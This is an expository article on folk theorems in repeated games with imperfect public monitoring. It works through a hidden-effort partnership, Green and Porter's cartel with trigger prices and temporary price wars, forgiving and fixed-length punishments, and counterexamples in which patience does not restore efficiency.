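# Folk theorems for repeated games with imperfect public monitoring, and strategies that reset play

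## The model: repeated play watched through a noisy public signal

A repeated game models a long relationship in which the same players face the same decision every period, and each can base today's choice on what has happened so far. Economists use such games to study cartels, business partnerships, informal insurance and the credibility of governments. In many of these relationships, nobody sees what the others do. Members of a cartel see the market price, which falls when a rival secretly sells more than agreed, but also when demand is weak. Business partners see whether a project succeeded, but a project can fail even when everyone worked hard. Game theorists call this imperfect public monitoring. All players see the same outcome, which depends partly on their actions and partly on luck.

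The best-known results about repeated games are the folk theorems, which describe the payoffs that patient players can sustain without an enforceable contract. They are called folk theorems because game theorists knew the first one in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. When players see each other's actions, they can sustain almost any reasonable payoff. Noise makes this harder because players must respond to bad outcomes to deter cheating, and some bad outcomes occur even when nobody has cheated.

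### A partnership with hidden effort

The one-period game that the players repeat is the stage game. Wolitzky (2024), in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stage game for two partners, each of whom chooses Effort or Shirk. The first number in each cell is partner 1's payoff:

| | Partner 2: Effort | Partner 2: Shirk |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner 1: Effort** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
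| **Partner 1: Shirk** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A partner's payoff is 1 higher from shirking than from working, whatever the other partner does. If the partners meet only once, both shirk and get 0. Shirking by both is the stage game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone.

Neither partner sees the other's effort. At the end of each period, both see a public signal, good or bad, such as the success or failure of a joint project. Let the good signal have probability p = 0.9 if both work, q = 0.6 if only one shirks, and less than q if both shirk. Even when both work, then, one period in ten ends in a false alarm, and a partner who shirks alone still produces a good signal six times in ten.

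Wolitzky treats the numbers in the table as expected payoffs, so that a partner can't work out what the other did from his own income. The income a partner actually receives depends only on his own action and the signal. With the probabilities above, a partner who works would receive 3 after a good signal and −7 after a bad one. That averages to 2 if the other partner works and −1 if the other shirks, as in the table, and he learns nothing from his income that he couldn't learn from the signal.

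### Adding up payoffs over time

The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a player puts on next period's payoff relative to today's. Patient players have δ near 1. Rasmusen (2006), in *Reputation and Repeated Games*, points out that a constant chance of the relationship ending has the same effect as impatience. Players who care equally about all periods, but whose partnership has a 1% chance of dissolving after each one, behave as if δ were 0.99. If the final date were known, however, both partners would shirk in the last period whatever had happened before. They would then have nothing to protect in the period before it, and the same argument applies to every earlier period.

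To keep long-run payoffs on the scale of the stage game, theorists multiply the discounted sum by (1−δ). The result is the average payoff:

(1−δ) × (u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …),

where u₁, u₂ and so on are the payoffs of successive periods. A partner who gets 2 in every period has an average payoff of 2 at any δ.

The continuation payoff is the average payoff a player expects from the next period on. The player's average payoff is therefore (1−δ) × today's payoff + δ × continuation payoff. Shirking raises today's payoff by 1, which adds 1−δ to the average payoff. To deter it, the partners must make shirking lower the expected continuation payoff by enough to outweigh that gain. Because actions are hidden, they can do this only by making future play depend on the signal.

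### Which payoffs are reasonable

An action profile is a list of what each player does, and a pair of payoffs is feasible if some mixture of action profiles yields it. For example, the partners could take turns shirking, and if they are patient, each would average about 1. The partnership's feasible payoffs fill the quadrilateral with corners (2,2), (3,−1), (0,0) and (−1,3).

Some feasible payoffs cannot arise in equilibrium, since no player has to accept −1 forever. In equilibrium, each player gets at least the minmax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can impose on a player who responds as well as possible. In the partnership it is 0, because the worst one partner can do to the other is shirk, and the best reply is to shirk too. The others may need to randomize to hold a player to the minmax payoff. Rasmusen gives an example, taken from a textbook by Fudenberg and Tirole, in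 which the punisher has two actions and the other player can get 1 against either of them, but only 0 if the punisher chooses between them by a coin toss.

A feasible payoff profile is individually rational if it gives every player at least their minmax payoff. In the partnership, these profiles range from (0,0) to (2,2) and include lopsided ones in which one partner gets as much as 8/3 and the other gets 0.

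### Perfect, public and private monitoring

How players can use the past depends on what each of them sees. Under perfect monitoring, everyone sees every action, as when partners work in the same room.

Under public monitoring, all players see the same signal but not one another's actions. The standard example is the cartel in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984). Its members choose output privately and then observe one market price, which depends on total output and a random demand shock.

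Under private monitoring, each player sees a signal of his own. *A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) describes firms that agree on a price and then worry about secret discounts. A firm cannot see what its rivals charge, so it has to infer cheating from the customers it loses. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly*, a 2016 commentary, describes how a firm responds to some bad weeks. A hasty accusation may start a price war, so the firm waits to see whether its average sales are worse than bad luck would explain. The more its sales normally vary, the longer it must wait.

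A rule of the form "after a bad signal, we all do this" requires a signal that everybody sees, which public monitoring provides. When the market price drops, every member of the cartel knows that every other member has seen it, and all can switch to a punishment in the same week. Under private monitoring, a firm may see only its own sales. When they drop, its rivals may have had an excellent week and suspect nothing. The firms then disagree about whether a punishment is due or already under way.

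### Strategies that depend only on the signals

Even with a public signal, each partner knows his own past actions and the other does not. A public strategy makes no use of that knowledge, so it prescribes the same action after the same sequence of signals, whatever the player did in the past.

A perfect public equilibrium (PPE) is a set of public strategies that form a Nash equilibrium from every date on, after every possible sequence of signals. The usual test for credible threats is subgame perfection, which requires equilibrium play in every subgame, meaning every part of the game that can stand as a game of its own. Levin (2006), in *Repeated Games II*, explains that this test has little force here because a subgame must begin at a point where all players know the whole past, and with hidden actions there is often no such point after the first period. The sequence of signals is common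 knowledge, however, so PPE can require equilibrium play after each sequence. If the signal reveals all actions, PPE and subgame perfection coincide.

Restricting players to public strategies usually doesn't change which outcomes are possible. If partner 2 reacts only to signals, partner 1 loses nothing by doing the same. Wolitzky also shows that when players do not randomize, every sequential equilibrium (the standard solution for games with hidden information) leads to the same outcomes as some PPE. This can fail when players randomize, because a player's own past action can then help him guess what the other did. Mailath, Matthews and Sekiguchi (2001), in *Private Strategies in Finitely Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, constructed three examples of equilibria that use such private knowledge, and found that making the public signal less informative can create outcomes that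 are better for everyone. So when a theorem rules out a payoff for PPE, an equilibrium outside that class may still reach it.

### The folk theorems when actions are visible

Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, used a simple threat. The players follow an agreed plan until someone departs from it, and then play a Nash equilibrium of the stage game forever. If the plan gives everyone more than that equilibrium does, and the players are patient enough, nobody departs. In the partnership with visible effort, a shirker gets 3 today and 0 from then on, an average of 3(1−δ), while a player who keeps working gets 2, so cooperation holds when δ is at least 1/3. The threat is credible because mutual shirking is a Nash equilibrium of the stage game.

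Friedman's theorem covers only payoffs above those of a stage-game equilibrium. In the partnership, this restriction excludes no payoffs above the minmax, since the equilibrium and minmax payoffs are both 0. But when two firms choose quantities, both earn a profit in the one-period equilibrium, and Friedman's threat cannot support an arrangement in which one of them earns less than that, even if it still earns more than its minmax payoff.

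Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, closed most of this gap. The difficulty is that holding an offender to the minmax payoff may hurt the punisher more than the offender. In one of their examples, the offender gets 0 during the punishment and the punisher gets −2 per period. The punisher must then face a longer punishment for failing to punish, whoever carries out that punishment must face a still longer one, and so on. Earlier proofs, by Aumann and Shapley and by Rubinstein, let these punishments grow without limit, which works if players do not discount future payoffs. It fails with discounting because players then give little weight to punishments far in the future.

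For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin removed the need for a ladder of punishments. After any deviation, both players minmax each other for a fixed number of periods and then return to the original plan. A deviation during the punishment restarts it. Players accept the punishment because the original plan resumes when it ends, and deviating only delays that. With this strategy, patient players can sustain every feasible payoff pair that gives each player more than their minmax payoff.

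With three or more players, the theorem also requires the set of feasible and individually rational payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players, so that the group can reward those who carry out a punishment without also rewarding the offender. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example where this condition fails. Three players each pick one of two options, and all three receive 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Any two of them can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, but no perfect equilibrium gives an average payoff below 1/4, however patient the players are. Whatever the three do, at least one of them can secure 1/4 by choosing well, and the others can't punish that player alone because all three always receive the same payoff.

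For each payoff in a large set, a folk theorem guarantees an equilibrium that delivers it, exactly or nearly, if the players are patient enough. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will reach, and partners who shirk forever are also in equilibrium. Rasmusen concludes that it is "meaningless" to claim that particular behaviour arises in a perfect equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game. This is a fair warning against explaining observed cooperation by pointing to an equilibrium that supports it. But it is a little too strong for games with noise, where the set of equilibrium payoffs can be much smaller than the feasible set, so the theory does rule out some feasible payoffs.

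The theorem is also a limit result. Wolitzky (2024) stresses in *Topics in Repeated Games* that it holds the stage game and the monitoring fixed as δ goes to 1, which leaves open how patience and the quality of information trade off.

### Why permanent punishment fails under noise

If the partners' effort is hidden again, they can base Friedman's threat on the signal. Both work until the first bad signal, then shirk forever. Wolitzky works out the result for general probabilities.

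Write v for the average payoff at the start. The partners get 2 today. With probability p the signal is good and they face the same prospect tomorrow; otherwise they get 0 from then on. So

v = 2(1−δ) + δpv, which gives v = 2(1−δ)/(1−δp).

A partner who shirks once gets 3(1−δ) + δqv instead. Working is at least as good whenever δ(3p−2q) ≥ 1. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, this means δ ≥ 2/3, so the strategy is an equilibrium for patient partners, though its payoff is a drawback.

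Both payoff columns below follow from the partnership's numbers. The last column shows the least that the continuation payoff must fall after a bad signal to deter shirking. Shirking raises the chance of a bad signal by p−q = 0.3, so the drop must be at least (1−δ)/(0.3δ).

| Discount factor δ | Average payoff, which is also what a bad signal costs | Smallest cost that deters shirking |
|---|---|---|
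| 2/3 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 0.999 | 0.02 | 0.003 |

The more patient the partners are, the lower their average discounted payoff, which falls to zero in the limit. Honest partners see their first bad signal after ten periods on average, and the chance that they are still cooperating after fifty periods is about half a percent. They therefore get about ten good periods worth 2 each, followed by zero in every later period. Those ten periods make up a large part of the future that matters to an impatient partner, but only a small part for a very patient one.

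When effort is visible, the same threat doesn't lower the partners' payoffs, because nobody ever carries it out. With noise, the partners carry it out sooner or later, even though both know that neither has done anything wrong. The last column of the table shows that at δ = 0.99 the punishment is more than five times as harsh as it needs to be.

This strategy fails, but others might do better. Fudenberg, Maskin and David Levine proved in 1994 that a folk theorem holds under noise if the signals are informative enough.

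### Resets

One natural fix is a reset, a rule that returns play to a fixed starting state after some event, whatever happened before that event.

The most familiar use of a reset is to end a punishment. Green and Porter's firms respond to a low price by producing competitive output for a fixed number of periods, then resume colluding as if nothing had happened. Fudenberg and Maskin's two-player strategy also punishes for a fixed time before returning to the original play, but its players observe each other's actions exactly.

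Partners can also reset the record on which they judge each other. They might count the bad signals over a block of, say, 100 periods, react only to the total, and then start a new count from zero. Two honest partners would expect about 10 bad signals per block, compared with about 40 if one of them shirked throughout. A gap that size is much harder to attribute to luck than a single failed project.

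Players can also restart the whole relationship, with the same partner or a new one. Berker and Conitzer (2024), in *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts*, study pairs in which each player follows a set sequence of actions and restarts it if the other deviates. Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker (2025), in *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts*, motivate this model with settings where people are anonymous and can leave, so a cheat can exploit one partner, walk away before being punished and do the same to the next. Low payoffs at the start of every relationship deter this, and both papers call that opening period hazing. Going back to the start therefore punishes a cheat who has to find a new partner, whereas Green and Porter's firms look forward to their reset because it ends a punishment.

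## Punishments that end and cooperation that restarts

Patient partners who punish forever after the first bad signal lose nearly all the gains from cooperation, because the punishment is far harsher than deterrence requires. They can make it milder by ending it after a fixed time, as the cartel in Green and Porter's model does, or by ignoring some bad signals. In a 1992 text excerpted in *The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)* (2005), David Pearce credits Green and Porter, and a companion paper by Porter alone, with the first analysis of discounted repeated games in which players have only noisy information about one another's actions.

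### Green and Porter's cartel

The firms sell the same product, choose their outputs in private and see only the market price. That price equals what their total output would normally fetch, multiplied by a random demand shock that averages 1 and that no firm observes.

The firms agree on a trigger price and follow a simple rule:

1. Each firm produces its share of a restricted total output, which keeps the price high.
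2. If the price stays at or above the trigger, the firms do the same in the next period.
3. If the price falls below the trigger, every firm switches to its Cournot output, the quantity it would choose in the Nash equilibrium of the one-period game. The firms keep this up for T periods, whatever happens to the price in the meantime.
4. They then return to the restricted output, and the trigger applies again.

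Suppose a firm expects a profit of m in a collusive period and c in a period of price war, and the price falls below the trigger with probability F when everyone complies. The value equation that Green and Porter derive then gives

average profit = c + (m − c) × (1−δ) / (1 − δ + δ(1−δᵀ)F).

A firm thus gets the competitive profit plus a fraction of the extra profit from collusion. The fraction shrinks when wars become more frequent (higher F) or longer (higher T). In one of Green and Porter's examples, the firms see a price every week, the chance of a trigger is 2.5% each week, and each war lasts ten weeks. The cartel colludes for about forty weeks between wars, so it has roughly one war a year. If the firms are very patient, they keep about 80% of the extra profit.

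A firm that produces a little more than its share earns more today but makes a price war more likely. Since firms can adjust output by small amounts, in equilibrium each firm's extra profit from producing slightly more must equal the added risk of a price war multiplied by what the war would cost the firm. The output that would maximise the industry's total profit may not meet this condition, in which case the cartel has to produce more.

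Green and Porter restrict the model to industries where firms can choose only quantities. The firms cannot divide the market by region or differentiate their products, so even if they suspected one firm of cheating, they could punish it only with a price war, which hurts them all.

### Why innocent firms fight price wars

No firm ever cheats in this equilibrium. Each firm knows its rivals' costs and can work out that none of them gains by overproducing. When the price collapses, the firms all conclude that demand was weak, but they start the price war anyway.

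The firms can trust one another only because they start a price war after a low price, even when they know its cause is innocent. If they ignored low prices whenever they were convinced that everybody had complied, they would ignore every low price, because they would always be convinced. Each firm could then overproduce without risking punishment, and the belief that everybody complies would no longer be justified.

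The price war is also credible once it has begun. If its rivals are producing their Cournot outputs, a firm's best response is to produce its own, and its choice doesn't affect when the war ends, so it can't gain by deviating alone. But the firms would all gain by agreeing to skip the war, which is a problem for the theory if they can renegotiate.

In Green and Porter's model, recurrent price wars are part of a stable cartel, and collusion would collapse without them. This gave economists a new explanation for a price that drops sharply, stays low and then recovers, without any visible change in costs or demand. Green and Porter describe two traditional explanations for this pattern. Either the established firms were fighting off a new competitor, or a cartel had broken down and later re-formed. Some people had concluded that competition authorities needn't intervene in such industries, since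 the cartels were failing by themselves.

The price wars also make collusion easier to detect. When firms can see each other's actions and Friedman's threat deters them from cheating, punishments never occur, so it may be hard to tell from prices alone whether the firms are colluding. A cartel that alternates between cooperation and price wars leaves a statistical trace, which Porter looked for in the records of an American railway cartel from the 1880s.

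### Forgiving some bad signals

In the partnership game, the payoff lost to such punishments can be calculated exactly. The partners start by working and keep working after every good signal. After a bad signal, they consult a random draw that both can see, such as the last digits of a lottery number. With probability φ they carry on as if the signal had been good, and otherwise they shirk forever. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lectures 5–6*, calls this strategy tolerant grim trigger. The draw has to be public because otherwise one partner might forgive while the other punishes.

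Let v be the average payoff at the start. The partners get 2 today. They face the same prospect tomorrow if the signal is good, which has probability p, or if it is bad and they forgive it. Hence

v = 2(1−δ) + δ(p + (1−p)φ)v, which gives v = 2(1−δ) / (1 − δ(p + (1−p)φ)).

The payoff rises with φ, so the partners want to forgive as often as they can. The limit comes from the temptation to shirk. A partner who shirks once gets 3 today and a good signal with probability q instead of p, so working is at least as good if

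v ≥ 3(1−δ) + δ(q + (1−q)φ)v.

At the best φ, the two sides are equal. Solving both equations gives

φ = (δ(3p−2q) − 1) / (δ(3p−2q−1)) and v = 2 − (1−p)/(p−q).

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, the average payoff is 2 − 0.1/0.3, or about 1.67. At δ = 0.9, the partners can forgive 78% of bad signals.

The solution requires φ to be at least zero, which gives the same threshold as for permanent punishment: δ(3p−2q) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 0.67 in the example. At that threshold φ is zero, so the partners forgive nothing and the two strategies coincide. At any higher δ, the tolerant version still yields 1.67, while the payoff from permanent punishment falls.

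When the signal is too noisy, even permanent punishment doesn't deter shirking, however patient the players are. If q stays at 0.6 and p is 0.73 or lower, the condition fails at every δ below 1.

Wolitzky also shows that 1.67 is the most the partners can get in any strongly symmetric equilibrium, meaning a PPE in which both take the same action after every sequence of signals. To see why, let V be the highest payoff in such an equilibrium. The equilibrium that yields it must begin with both partners working, since starting with mutual shirking would only delay the good periods. The continuation payoff after a good signal can't exceed V. After a bad signal, it must be lower by at least (1−δ)/(δ(p−q)), or the partners would shirk. A bad signal occurs with probability 1−p even when both work, so

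V ≤ 2(1−δ) + δV − (1−p)(1−δ)/(p−q),

and rearranging gives V ≤ 2 − (1−p)/(p−q).

More elaborate symmetric punishments therefore don't help. The partners might respond to a bad signal with a milder arrangement worth, say, 1.3 to each. A lottery between full cooperation, worth 1.67, and permanent shirking, worth 0, can give them the same expected payoff and the same incentives.

### Punishing for a fixed time

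Partners who have no lottery, or who don't want to risk a permanent breakdown, can do what Green and Porter's firms do. After a bad signal, they both shirk for T periods and then start again. They get nothing during the punishment and a payoff of v once they restart, which is worth δᵀv when the punishment begins. Under the tolerant strategy, the expected continuation payoff after a bad signal is φv, so a certain punishment of T periods has the same value as a random permanent one with φ = δᵀ.

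At δ = 0.9, the partners need δᵀ to be no higher than 0.78. Two periods of punishment give 0.81, which is slightly too lenient, and three give 0.73. The table compares the average payoff from always working with the payoff from shirking once and then returning to the strategy:

| Length of punishment | Always working | Shirking once | Does it deter shirking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 1.83 | 1.89 | No |
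| 2 periods | 1.71 | 1.72 | No |
| 3 periods | 1.61 | 1.59 | Yes |
| 10 periods | 1.26 | 1.14 | Yes |
| Forever | 1.05 | 0.87 | Yes |

The shortest punishment that works yields a payoff of 1.61. It falls short of 1.67 only because T has to be a whole number. The partners can get 1.67 if they use a public random draw to set the punishment's length, with a probability of about 40% for three periods and two periods otherwise.

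The two kinds of punishment have about the same value at the start but lead to very different observed behavior. At δ = 0.9, partners who use the random permanent punishment cooperate for 45 periods on average and then never again. With three-period punishments, they cooperate in about ten of every thirteen periods for as long as the relationship lasts. Only the second pattern resembles the recurrent price wars that Green and Porter wanted to explain.

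How long a punishment must last depends on how often bad luck occurs. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, illustrates this with a version of Jean Tirole's cartel model. Two firms privately set prices for the same product, and the cheaper firm takes the whole market. With probability μ there is no demand. A firm that sells nothing can't tell whether its rival undercut it or there were no customers, so it starts a price war of T periods in which both firms sell at cost.

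In this model, undercutting doubles a firm's profit for one period but certainly leads to a price war. The firms want the war to last just long enough to deter undercutting. At δ = 0.9, that takes two periods if demand vanishes one time in ten, and four if it vanishes three times in ten. Even an endless war deters undercutting only if δ is at least 1/(2(1−μ)), where μ is the probability that demand vanishes. If μ is above one half, that threshold exceeds 1 and the firms can't collude however patient they are.

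### Why more patience doesn't reduce the loss

Full cooperation would give each partner 2, so the best symmetric strategy loses a third of a point. The formula for this loss doesn't include the discount factor, so very patient partners do no better, even though they care more about the future and one might expect a mild threat to keep them honest.

Shirking gains a partner 1 today and raises the probability of a bad signal by 0.3. To deter shirking, a bad signal must therefore lower his expected future payoff by 1/0.3, or about 3.33, measured in units of today's payoff. Honest partners get a bad signal in one period out of ten, so each loses an expected 0.33 per period. That leaves each with an average payoff of 1.67 instead of 2, and no step in this calculation depends on δ.

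Patience changes only how the partners arrange the cost of 3.33:

| Discount factor δ | Chance that a bad signal ends cooperation (1−φ) | Cost if it does, in units of today's payoff | Expected cost of a bad signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 100% | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 0.9 | 22% | 15 | 3.33 |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 165 | 3.33 |
| 0.999 | 0.20% | 1,665 | 3.33 |

More patient partners place more weight on future cooperation, so the threat of losing it deters them more and they can end it less often. But they lose more when it ends, and these two effects cancel exactly.

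When punishments have a fixed length, very patient partners lose about 1.67 in each period of punishment, so they need about two periods to lose 3.33, whether δ is 0.99 or 0.999. They cooperate in ten of every twelve periods and punish in two, so their payoff again averages about 1.67.

Better information raises the payoff. If p were 0.99 instead of 0.9, with q still 0.6, false alarms would be a tenth as common and the payoff would rise to 1.97. If p stayed at 0.9 and q fell to 0.3, a bad signal would be stronger evidence of shirking and the payoff would rise to 1.83. The loss depends on how much more likely the bad signal is when a partner shirks. In the original example it is four times as likely, and since the gain from shirking is 1, the loss is 1/(4−1), or a third.

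### Choosing the trigger price

A cartel has more choices than the two partners because a price can be slightly low or extremely low. Levin explains that a lower trigger price makes price wars less frequent but cheating more tempting, while longer wars discourage cheating but waste more profit. Porter's *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies* (1981, journal version 1983) works out what firms should do if they choose the trigger price and the length of the war to maximise their own profits.

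He found that the cartel should generally produce more than the quantity that maximises joint profit in a single period, because a firm's temptation to cheat is strongest when the cartel restricts output most. Near the joint maximum, a small increase in output barely reduces the cartel's profit, but it weakens the temptation and lets the firms make their price wars rarer or shorter. The best total output never falls, and may rise, as demand becomes noisier or the number of firms grows. With very many firms, it reaches the Cournot level, which is what the firms would produce without colluding.

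Pearce reports, in the text excerpted in *The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)*, that Porter also found a permanent price war is often optimal. This result seems to contradict the case for punishments that end.

The partnership example shows why, if the partners can tell an ordinary failure from a disaster. Suppose that when both work, an ordinary failure has probability 0.08 and a disaster 0.02, and that when one shirks, each has probability 0.2. The combined probability of failure or disaster is then the same as that of the bad signal before. If the partners treat both outcomes alike, each gets 1.67. But shirking makes a disaster ten times as likely and an ordinary failure only two and a half times as likely. If the partners punish only disasters, the loss falls to 1/(10−1) and each gets 1.89.

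Because disasters are rare, the punishment for one has to be harsher. The partners need a δ of at least 0.75 instead of 0.67, and at that threshold the punishment must last forever. Pearce gives the same reason for preferring severe punishments. If firms punish more mildly, they have to punish after a wider range of prices, which separates good conduct from bad less well. In *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986) allowed the firms to use any symmetric strategy and found that they need only two output levels, one from the best equilibrium and one from the worst.

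Ending a punishment is therefore most useful when the signal is coarse. Two partners who see only success or failure never get stronger evidence of cheating than one failure, so as they become more patient they have to shorten the punishment or apply it less often. A cartel that sees prices can instead lower the price that triggers punishment. If the evidence of cheating grew stronger without limit as prices fell, a very patient cartel could reduce its loss almost to zero. With only two signals, symmetric punishments leave the loss at a third of a point.

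## Counterexamples: games in which patience does not restore efficiency

If the two partners always act alike, each loses at least a third of a point. *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) constructs a partnership in which treating the partners unequally, for instance by punishing only one of them after a failure, doesn't help. The partnership's equilibrium payoffs stay a fixed distance below efficiency, however patient the partners are.

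### A partnership that overworks

Two partners choose effort levels a₁ and a₂, which can be any numbers from zero up. Their project succeeds with probability a₁ + a₂, or for certain if the sum is 1 or more. Both see whether it succeeded, but neither sees the other's effort. A success is worth 1 to each partner and a failure 0, and effort costs k times its square. Partner 1's expected payoff is therefore

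min(a₁ + a₂, 1) − k·a₁²,

where k (q in the original paper) measures how costly effort is. A partner bears the full cost of working harder but receives only half of the benefit, so in a single period both work too little. With k = 2.8, the value that Radner and colleagues use for their diagram, the numbers are:

| | Effort of each partner | Chance of success | Payoff of each partner |
|---|---|---|---|
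| One-period equilibrium | 0.18 | 36% | 0.268 |
| Upper bound for the repeated game | 0.50 | 100% | 0.300 |
| Efficient and equal | 0.36 | 71% | 0.357 |

Repetition yields at most 36% of the possible gain from cooperation. The bound, 1 − k/4, does not include the discount factor.

The proof starts from the best equilibrium, the one with the highest average payoff V for the two partners. Whatever they do after a success is itself an equilibrium, so it can't be worth more than V. Their only source of incentives is therefore to make a failure costly. Suppose a failure lowers each partner's future payoff by x, measured in units of today's payoff. A success is then worth 1 + x more to him than a failure, and he chooses effort (1 + x)/(2k). Subtracting the cost of effort and the expected cost of failures gives

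V ≤ 3(1 + x)²/(4k) − x.

Unequal incentives would not raise this average. They would lead to unequal efforts, which have a higher total cost because cost rises with the square of effort.

The right-hand side is convex in x, so it is largest at one end of the range. At x = 0 there is no punishment, and the partners get their one-period payoff. At x = k − 1 each works at ½, the project never fails, and the payoff is 1 − k/4. Intermediate values do worse than the better of these two, including x = 1, which is needed to induce the efficient effort. At k = 2.8, for example, the project would still fail 29% of the time with x = 1, and each partner's payoff would be only 0.07 after subtracting the expected punishment.

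The partners can reach the bound with a simple strategy. Each puts in effort ½ until the first failure, after which both play the one-period equilibrium forever. At k = 2.8, this deters slacking if δ is at least 0.982. Since the project can't fail when both comply, they never carry out the punishment. Their loss relative to the efficient plan comes from working too hard, which they accept because it rules out punishment when neither has slacked.

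The equal efficient payoff is out of reach for every k between 2 and 3. Efficient arrangements in which one partner does more of the work give a lower average. In the most unequal of these, where one partner's payoff is zero, the average is 27/(32k). At k = 2.8 this is 0.301, just above the bound of 0.300. For k between about 2.79 and 3, every efficient payoff pair that gives neither partner less than zero has an average above the bound. For k of 3 or more, repetition gains the partners nothing over the one-period equilibrium.

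Radner and colleagues prove the bound for pure strategies. They state that it extends to mixed strategies but omit the argument, which they describe as lengthy.

### No discounting at all

The result is different when partners don't discount and care only about their long-run average payoff. Radner proved in *Repeated Partnership Games with Imperfect Monitoring and No Discounting* (1986) that, under a convexity condition, such partners can reach every efficient payoff pair that gives both of them more than the one-period equilibrium does. In the example above, each partner can get 0.357 at a discount rate of zero, but no more than an average of 0.300 at any positive rate.

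Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990) explain in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* that Radner's strategies use the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far a running total of random outcomes strays from its expected value. Players are punished when the total crosses a suitably chosen line. If nobody cheats, this happens only finitely often, so the punishments don't affect long-run average payoffs. A partner who cheats infinitely often is very likely to trigger a substantial punishment.

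In the running example, a good signal has probability p = 0.9 if both partners work and q = 0.6 if one shirks. Over a million periods, partners who always work expect 100,000 bad signals, and the threshold given by the law of the iterated logarithm is roughly 700 above that. A partner who shirks in only 1% of the periods adds about 3,000 bad signals.

Such a test ignores a single period of shirking. This does no harm if partners care only about their long-run average payoff, because shirking any finite number of times doesn't raise that average. With any discounting, shirking for one period brings a real gain, so the partners must use that period's signal to deter it. The theorem without discounting is therefore a poor guide to partners who are very patient but still discount the future.

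### One bad signal, two suspects

Both partners in the running example will keep working only if a bad signal reduces each one's future payoff by at least 3.33, measured in units of today's payoff. They could punish partner 1 by having him work in later periods while partner 2 shirks, but partner 2 would then benefit from a bad signal. If he received the full 3.33 that partner 1 lost, his gain from shirking would double, because he would get 1 today and, by making a bad signal more likely, another 0.3 × 3.33 = 1 in expected future payoff.

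A bad signal is equally likely whichever partner shirked, so the only way to keep both working is to make both worse off when it occurs. Wolitzky calls this value destruction, as opposed to a transfer of value from one player to the other.

The argument that limits symmetric strategies to 1.67 each therefore also limits the sum of the two payoffs in any perfect public equilibrium (PPE), symmetric or not. Suppose first that the partners don't randomize, and that the equilibrium with the highest sum starts with both working. They get 4 between them today, and a bad signal must lower the sum by twice what each partner has to lose. The sum is then at most

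4 − 2(1−p)/(p−q) = 3.33.

Starting with only one partner working doesn't help. The sum of payoffs today would be 2, so the highest sum could be no more than 2, which is less than the total from the symmetric strategies that give each partner 1.67. Those symmetric strategies therefore achieve the highest possible sum.

Radner and colleagues describe the same obstacle in terms of rewards. If a partner's payoff falls after bad outcomes, it must rise above its average after good ones. When both partners' actions are hidden, both payoffs must be able to rise above their averages together, so the averages can't lie on the efficient frontier. If only one party's action is hidden, the other can give up what the first receives. This is why Radner could show in 1985 that a patient principal and agent get close to efficiency.

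Fudenberg and colleagues attribute the inefficiency to having too few signals, so many different combinations of effort produce the same odds of success. If the signal distinguished one partner's deviations from the other's, a condition called pairwise full rank, the partners could use transfers.

### Do random effort and different shares help?

The ceiling of 3.33 also holds for mixed actions, because mixing weakens the evidence of shirking and lowers today's payoffs. If the other partner works, shirking raises the chance of a bad signal from 0.1 to 0.4, which makes it four times as likely. If the other partner shirks, it raises the chance from 0.4 to 1 − r, where r is the probability of a good signal when both shirk. Even if r is zero, that makes a bad signal only two and a half times as likely.

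Kobayashi, Ohta and Sekiguchi (2008), in *Optimal Sharing Rules in Repeated Partnerships*, prove this kind of bound for partners who differ in productivity and in the cost of effort, and who agree at the outset how to divide the income from each success. The choice of division doesn't reduce the loss for patient partners, because a larger share for one is a smaller share for the other, and the bound on the sum of their payoffs is the same for every division. Changing the shares after good or bad outcomes doesn't reduce the loss either.

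The division does affect how patient the partners have to be. If effort costs both the same, the best division gives the less productive partner the larger share, since he can free-ride on a more productive colleague and so has more reason to shirk. The partners can also agree to throw away their income during punishments, which makes punishments harsher and lets less patient partners cooperate but doesn't raise the upper limit on their payoffs. If the project isn't productive enough, repetition doesn't help, and the partners can do no better than give all the income to the more productive one, who then works alone.

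Kobayashi and colleagues use a reset to reach the ceiling at high discount factors. Their partners follow the harsh rule of shirking forever after one bad signal, except that a public random draw at the start of each period may restart the game. In the running example at δ = 0.9, the right chance of a restart is 26% per period. The harsh rule works best at δ = 2/3, where it is only just severe enough to deter shirking, and the restarts make the partners behave as if that were their discount factor. Each gets 1.67, and a bad signal leads on average to just under three periods of shirking.

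### A long-lived player and a stream of newcomers

Hidden effort is not the only source of lasting inefficiency. In an example by Fudenberg and colleagues, one long-run player meets a new opponent in every period. Each newcomer knows the full history of past actions but cares only about the current period. The long-run player's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
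| **Up** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 | −1, −100 |
| **Down** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |

The long-run player would like her opponents to choose Left. They choose Middle if they expect Up and Right if they are sure of Down. They choose Left only if the probability of Down is between 1/2 and 100/101. Her best plan is to play Up and Down with equal probability, which keeps them at Left and gives her an average payoff of 3.

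A patient long-run player can get a payoff of 3 if later opponents can check the coin toss itself, but if they see only whether she went Up or Down, she can never get more than 2, whatever her discount factor.

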